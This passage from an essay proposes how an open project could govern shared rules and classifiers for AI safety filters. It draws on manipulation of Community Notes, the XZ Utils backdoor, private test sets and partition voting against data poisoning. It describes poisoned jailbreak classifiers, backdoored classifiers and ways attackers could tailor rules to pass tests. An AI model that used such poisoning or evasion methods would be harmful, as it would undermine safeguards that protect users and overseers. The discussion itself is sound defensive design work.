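Community Notes lets users of the social network X add short explanations to misleading posts. Other users rate each note, and X shows it to everyone only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, explain the calculation at its core, which Meta also uses. A program estimates the rating that user *u* gives note *n* as

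*r* = μ + *i*(*u*) + *i*(*n*) + *f*(*u*) · *f*(*n*)

Here μ is the average tendency to rate notes as helpful, and *i*(*u*) is how generously this user rates compared with others. The program infers the user's viewpoint, *f*(*u*), from past ratings and places it on a scale that usually corresponds to political orientation. The note's slant is *f*(*n*), and *i*(*n*) measures support for the note that raters' viewpoints don't explain. X generally shows the note only if *i*(*n*) exceeds 0.40.

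Suppose μ and *i*(*u*) add up to 0.3 for every user, and the users sit at two points on the scale, +0.5 and −0.5. A "helpful" rating counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0. If one side finds a note helpful and the other doesn't, the program attributes the difference to viewpoint. The note's score is then the midpoint between the two sides, less 0.3:

0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2

X doesn't show the divided note, which scores 0.2. If both sides found it helpful, it would score 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 and X would show it. Ten times as many votes from the first side would still leave the divided note at 0.2. The real program also shrinks all these numbers somewhat.

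The program is vulnerable because users choose which notes to rate and how, which lets them influence the viewpoint it assigns to them. A group could give its accounts contrasting rating histories and then have them all support the same note. Selvam and colleagues simulated this with X's data. Among notes with at least ten ratings and a below-median score, up to 10.7% would have passed the threshold with fewer than ten extra ratings. Ten accounts would cost an attacker about $30 a month.

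The simulation left out X's other safeguards, such as its search for accounts that repeatedly vote together, so an attack on the real system would probably be harder. Four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes, and X adopted their proposed defence. The defence calculates a second score from ratings that X requested from contributors, and holds a note back if the two scores differ too much. If X requested ratings from a random 1% of users, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts.

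Attackers can also try to keep good notes from appearing. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published program on 20,000 artificial notes and 10,750 artificial raters. The program ignores raters who often disagree with its final decisions. This defense worked until about 12% of raters consistently voted against notes they considered helpful. Beyond that point, the bad raters changed the decisions that the program used to evaluate them, and no helpful notes appeared. Cloudmark's spam filter evaluates its users in a similar way but is expected to be safe as long as most trusted users are honest. The 12% figure may not apply to X, because the simulated system withheld more than 40% of helpful notes even when everyone was honest.

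*Needs More Ratings* (2026) reports that X has since tightened its thresholds and, since late 2025, has used a second scoring model that can publish notes with fewer ratings. It also notes that nobody has formally worked out what this kind of ranking guarantees.

Agreement on a note takes time. According to *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025), the notes that X published appeared a median of 6.2 hours and an average of 21.7 hours after they were written. The first helpful note appeared a median of 15.3 hours after the original post. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) gives an average of 15 hours, by which time a post has typically reached 80% of its audience. Most notes never get a verdict, including 87.9% of notes on health, according to *Beyond the Crowd* (2025).

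The shortage of raters has since become worse. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) reports that between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, the number of submitted notes rose 1.59 times while ratings per note fell by 35%. Total ratings therefore barely grew:

1.59 × 0.65 ≈ 1.03

A wait of 15 hours would be acceptable for most safety rules, but five maintainers are far too few for this method. It might suit a large platform where people disagree about training labels, such as whether to label a chatbot's response as safe when it changes the subject, but it hasn't been tested there either.

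### When the maintainer is the attacker

In 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan began contributing to XZ Utils, free compression software that many Linux systems include. According to Lins and colleagues, Lasse Collin maintained the project as an unpaid hobby, and in 2022 an account called Jigar Kumar complained about his slow pace and pressed him for changes. By December, Jia Tan was accepting changes alone.

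In 2023, Jia Tan became a contact for XZ at OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that looks for faults in open-source software by running it on huge numbers of unusual inputs. Jia Tan then asked OSS-Fuzz to test XZ with one feature switched off, and the backdoor later relied on that feature. A bot marked the request as ready to accept because it came from a listed maintainer, and OSS-Fuzz soon accepted it.

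In February 2024, Jia Tan added test files with hidden code to the project and released a new version the next day. The script that extracted the hidden code was in the release archive but not in the public repository. On affected systems, anyone with the right key could run commands without logging in. Andres Freund revealed the backdoor on March 29, almost five weeks after the release. Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026) note in *Not In My Git Yard* that unusual performance led to its discovery. Lins and colleagues knew of no evidence that the attacker had used the backdoor.

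Signed releases wouldn't have stopped this attack. A signature shows that a release came from the holder of a key, and Jia Tan was a legitimate maintainer. The malicious archives came with signature files. A public log of releases wouldn't have revealed the attack either, because it mainly helps an honest maintainer notice that a thief has used her key.

Comparing the archive with the repository would have revealed the extra script. But many projects add files to their archives by hand, so the difference might not have looked suspicious. Lins and colleagues recommend building each archive from the repository with a public, automatic process. Jia Tan would then have had to put the script in the repository, where others could read it.

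Two-person approval would have prevented Jia Tan from adding the test files alone. But the second reviewer couldn't have checked the files by reading them, because they were compressed data and one was supposed to be corrupt. Collin already trusted Jia Tan and had approved an earlier change of contact at OSS-Fuzz. OSS-Fuzz, an outside party, could have refused the request to weaken its tests. A second approval would have made the attack harder, but there is little reason to think it would have been enough to stop it.

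Jailbreak collections have the same problem with unreadable material, because some real jailbreaks are encoded or look like random characters. Lins and colleagues suggest that projects store the commands that generate a test file instead of the file itself. A safety project could ask for the program that produced a strange prompt and rerun it. Nobody has tested this as a defence against poisoned datasets, and it wouldn't work for prompts collected from real users.

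The project should also require separate approval for any change to its tests or review rules. Otherwise a trusted maintainer could weaken a test and submit a bad rule months later.

### A week in the queue

After two maintainers approve the court-transcript rule, it stays in a public queue for seven days. Anyone can read it and object before companies receive it.

The choice of seven days comes from software security. William Woodruff examined ten attacks on open-source software, including XZ, and argued that users should delay updates. *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) reports that eight of the ten attacks had windows of less than a week, so users who waited seven days would have avoided those eight, but not XZ.

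*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that used an automatic update tool. It found that 135 had adopted the tool's waiting period, and seven days was by far the most common setting. The study didn't test whether the delay protected these projects.

Critics object that people who wait depend on others to be attacked first. *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes Cal Paterson's alternative, a queue at the distributor, so that nobody receives a new version automatically until the wait is over. Paterson would also notify the maintainers when a release enters the queue, which could alert them if a thief is using their account. Woodruff replied that security companies, which have a financial incentive to find malicious code, do much of the checking.

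That reply is less reassuring for safety rules, because a small project can't assume that outsiders will study its queue. The imagined project therefore assigns one maintainer to study it each week. If nobody did this, the delay might achieve nothing.

The delay also leaves users unprotected against the jailbreak. An emergency exception would help, but an attacker could claim an emergency too. The project could release an urgent rule immediately in a weaker form that flags messages for a person to check instead of blocking them. The rule would lapse after seven days unless it passed the full review. Ad blockers already limit what rules from less trusted sources can do, but this version for AI filters is untested.

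### Testing for rare errors

During the wait, the project runs the rule on harmless requests. If the rule wrongly hits a share *p* of them, the chance that a test on *n* random requests reveals nothing is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

For a rule that hits 1 in 1,000 harmless requests, a test on 3,000 would miss the problem about 5% of the time:

0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05

For a rule that hits 1 in 100,000, the same test would miss it about 97% of the time:

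0.99999^3,000 ≈ 0.97

The rarer error still matters because a company with ten million harmless requests a day would block 100 of them. The project would need to test about 300,000 random requests to reduce its chance of missing this error to 5%. A test with 65,000 harmless samples, the number Agent Threat Rules used, would miss it about half the time.

The error becomes much easier to find if the project knows whom it affects. Suppose requests that contain court transcripts make up 1 in 5,000 harmless requests, and the rule blocks 1 in 20 of those:

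1/5,000 × 1/20 = 1/100,000

A test on just 60 requests with transcripts would miss the error about 5% of the time:

0.95^60 ≈ 0.05

These 60 requests are as informative as 300,000 random ones. The project could therefore divide its 3,000 test requests among 50 small groups, such as lawyers, nurses and security researchers, with 60 for each. Testing each group separately matters because one of the poisoned jailbreak classifiers in the experiments rejected nearly all questions about professional law and few others. Somebody has to collect realistic requests from every group and keep them up to date, and the test can't reveal an error in a group nobody included.

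The project should also compare the filter's verdicts before and after the change, on harmless requests and known attacks. A reviewer then needs to read only the requests whose verdict changed. Kokkonis and colleagues developed Lily, a related method for software that runs the old and new versions on the same inputs and raises an alarm when the new version does something both new and unusual. In ten-minute tests, it detected 90% of backdoored changes and 83% of backdoored releases, with false alarms for 0.2% of safe changes and 4.3% of safe releases.

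Those results don't carry over directly to AI filters. Lily monitors a program's system calls, and a classifier with a backdoor makes no unusual ones. Comparing verdicts would reveal the backdoor only if a test request happened to contain the attacker's chosen feature. Kokkonis and colleagues also considered attackers who tamper with the tests so that bad behaviour looks normal, which is another reason to review changes to tests separately.

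### Fifty models and a vote

The project needs another defence for the training examples. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each and uses the verdict that gets the most votes. Adding or removing one example changes only one part, so it can change only one vote.

Levine and Feizi assign each example to a part by its content. With 50 parts, a contributor who sent 60 examples would reach about 35 of the 50 models on average. The imagined project instead sends everything from one contributor to the same model. The mathematical guarantee then applies to contributors, however many examples each sends. Levine and Feizi didn't test this version.

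Suppose 38 of the 50 models judge a request to be allowed and 12 do not. Each bad contributor can switch at most one vote, which takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. If 13 bad contributors all succeed, the result is a tie:

38 − 13 = 25

12 + 13 = 25

Reversing the verdict outright would take 14. The project has to decide in advance how to settle ties. If a tie counts as "allowed", the original verdict survives 13 bad contributors. If a tie counts as "not allowed", it is certain to survive only 12. For a winning side with *a* votes and a losing side with *b*, the guaranteed number is

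(*a* − *b*) / 2, rounded down, if ties favour the winning side

(*a* − *b* − 1) / 2, rounded down, if they don't

This would be a strong defence against the attacks in which about 250 planted documents were enough to poison a model of any size, because a contributor would control only one vote whether they sent 250 examples or 25,000. But a person with 14 accounts counts as 14 contributors, so the guarantee depends on how well the project checks who owns each account. The guarantee also doesn't make the verdict correct, because most of the models may be wrong even without an attack.

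Each model learns from far less data, which makes it less accurate. Levine and Feizi tested the method on 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. Individual models averaged 56.4% accuracy, and 50 of them voting together reached 70.2%. For half of the test photographs, the classification was correct and guaranteed not to change if up to nine training examples were added or removed. With 250 models, accuracy fell to 55.7% and the guarantee covered only five examples, because the individual models had become too inaccurate to agree.

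The results were much better when attackers could change only labels. Every model could then learn from all the photographs without their labels, and only the labels had to be divided among the models. With 250 models, accuracy was 90.3%, and half of the photographs had a guarantee against 124 changed labels. This version would suit a project that collects the texts itself and asks the public only to label them.

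*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that voting of this kind comes close to the best protection possible if its unproved conjecture is true and each model learns as efficiently as it can. Safety classifiers usually start from a model that already knows language, so they might lose less accuracy than the photograph classifiers did, but this would need testing. Running 50 models on every request would also be expensive unless they were small.

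### Staged release and rollback

After the seven days, participating companies run the rule in shadow mode for three days. They record the requests it would have blocked, without blocking them. Then they switch on blocking for 10% of requests, and a few days later for all of them.

Shadow mode is much better at finding rare errors than enforcing a rule on a small share of requests. At the company with ten million harmless requests a day, a rule that wrongly matches 1 in 100,000 would produce 100 false matches a day in shadow mode, which one person could read in an hour or two. If the company instead enforced the rule on a random 1% of its traffic, it would block about one harmless request a day, and the user who sent it might not complain.

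Staff see private messages when they read the hits, so some companies may share only totals with the project. A total could show that a rule hits far more requests than expected, but it wouldn't show whether the hits were harmless. Shadow mode also can't expose a backdoor that nobody has used yet.

Paterson cites Debian's stable version, which consists of older software that has already gone through checks, as a successful example of delayed distribution. ROOST plans a shadow mode for its rule engine. Neither example measures how well gradual release stops deliberate poisoning.

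If an update goes wrong, companies need a quick way to return to the previous version. Each rule has its own number, so they can switch off one and keep the others. For a classifier, the project keeps the previous weights and the exact dataset used to train them. Switching back can bring back an old weakness, though, and in this case the court-transcript jailbreak would start working again.

An attacker could exploit that by sending false complaints about a good rule. A complaint with some evidence therefore only returns the rule to shadow mode, and deleting the rule takes the same two approvals as adding it. This untested arrangement would limit the lasting damage from a false complaint, but the attacker might still gain a few days in which the jailbreak worked.

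### Expiry, appeal and withdrawal

Each rule expires after a year unless a maintainer confirms that it is still useful. A project with 652 rules, the number in Agent Threat Rules in June 2026, would have to recheck about 13 a week. EasyList, with more than 71,000 rules, would have to recheck about 1,370 a week. Larger projects could automatically renew rules that still match confirmed attacks and have drawn no complaints.

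Problems can still go unnoticed for months under annual checks. If EasyList's editors had rechecked their exception for shackvideo.com every November, they would have found the problem only about two months sooner.

Expiry should also depend on what a rule does. An exception stops working on its expiry date because an outdated one can let attacks go undetected. An expired blocking rule goes back into shadow mode, where the maintainers can see whether the attack returns. Otherwise, attackers could wait for good rules to lapse.

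Suppose, four months after the release, a legal advice centre reports that a company's chatbot rejects its transcripts. The 60 test requests had all come from courts in one country, and the rule matches a phrase common in another country. The centre doesn't need an account to appeal, unlike the college whose website remained on PhishTank. A maintainer who didn't approve the rule handles the appeal and replies within seven days, the limit that the guidelines for email blocklists recommend.

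She tests the transcript herself instead of relying on the centre's reputation. If she couldn't reproduce the error, she would need to look more closely at who was complaining, as AdGuard did. She also checks that the transcript isn't a disguised attack, and a second maintainer has to agree before it is added to the harmless test requests.

The maintainers withdraw the rule and publish its number and the reason, so that companies can remove it and recheck the requests it blocked. They also reread the contributor's 60 examples and find that several are ordinary transcripts. Because the project uses partition voting, it retrains only the one model out of 50 that learned from her data. If it had trained a single classifier, it would have to retrain the entire model.

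Companies that trained their own classifiers on the examples have to do the retraining themselves, and the project can only notify them. The project doesn't ban the contributor, because an honest person could have made the same mistake, but it rereads her earlier submissions, which the records of origin make easy to find.

### Public rules and private tests

X publishes the Community Notes source code and, after 48 hours, its users' ratings. Selvam and colleagues calculated that an attacker could use this material to predict how the system would score notes, for no more than about $20 and a few hours of computing. But the same openness allowed them to find the weakness and propose a defence. Lins and colleagues credit open code with helping many experts analyse the XZ backdoor quickly. They believe similar attacks are possible in closed software, where outsiders couldn't help with the analysis.

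The imagined project publishes its rules, the reason for each one and its full change history. People whose messages the rules block can then find out why, and outside researchers can look for mistakes. Attackers can also read the rules and word their prompts to avoid them. Keeping the rules secret would slow them down, but they could still learn a good deal about the rules by trying different prompts on any product that uses the list.

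The case for keeping some tests private is stronger. If all 3,000 test requests were public, a hostile contributor could adjust a bad rule until it passed them all. The project therefore publishes its methods and a sample from each group, but uses fresh private requests for the final decision. Contributors learn only whether the rule passed, but someone who submits many slightly different rules can still use those results to work out what the tests contain. For this reason, the project limits repeated attempts and replaces the private requests every few months. It then publishes the old ones, with personal details removed, so that outsiders can check its past decisions.

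Private tests don't protect against a maintainer who can read them. The project could give the tests to someone who can't accept rules, so that a person in Jia Tan's position couldn't tailor a rule to pass them. The person who holds the tests could still reject good rules without having to explain why, so a contributor whose rule fails can ask for a second person to repeat the test. Nobody has tested this division of power, and a project with five volunteers may struggle to find two more people it trusts.
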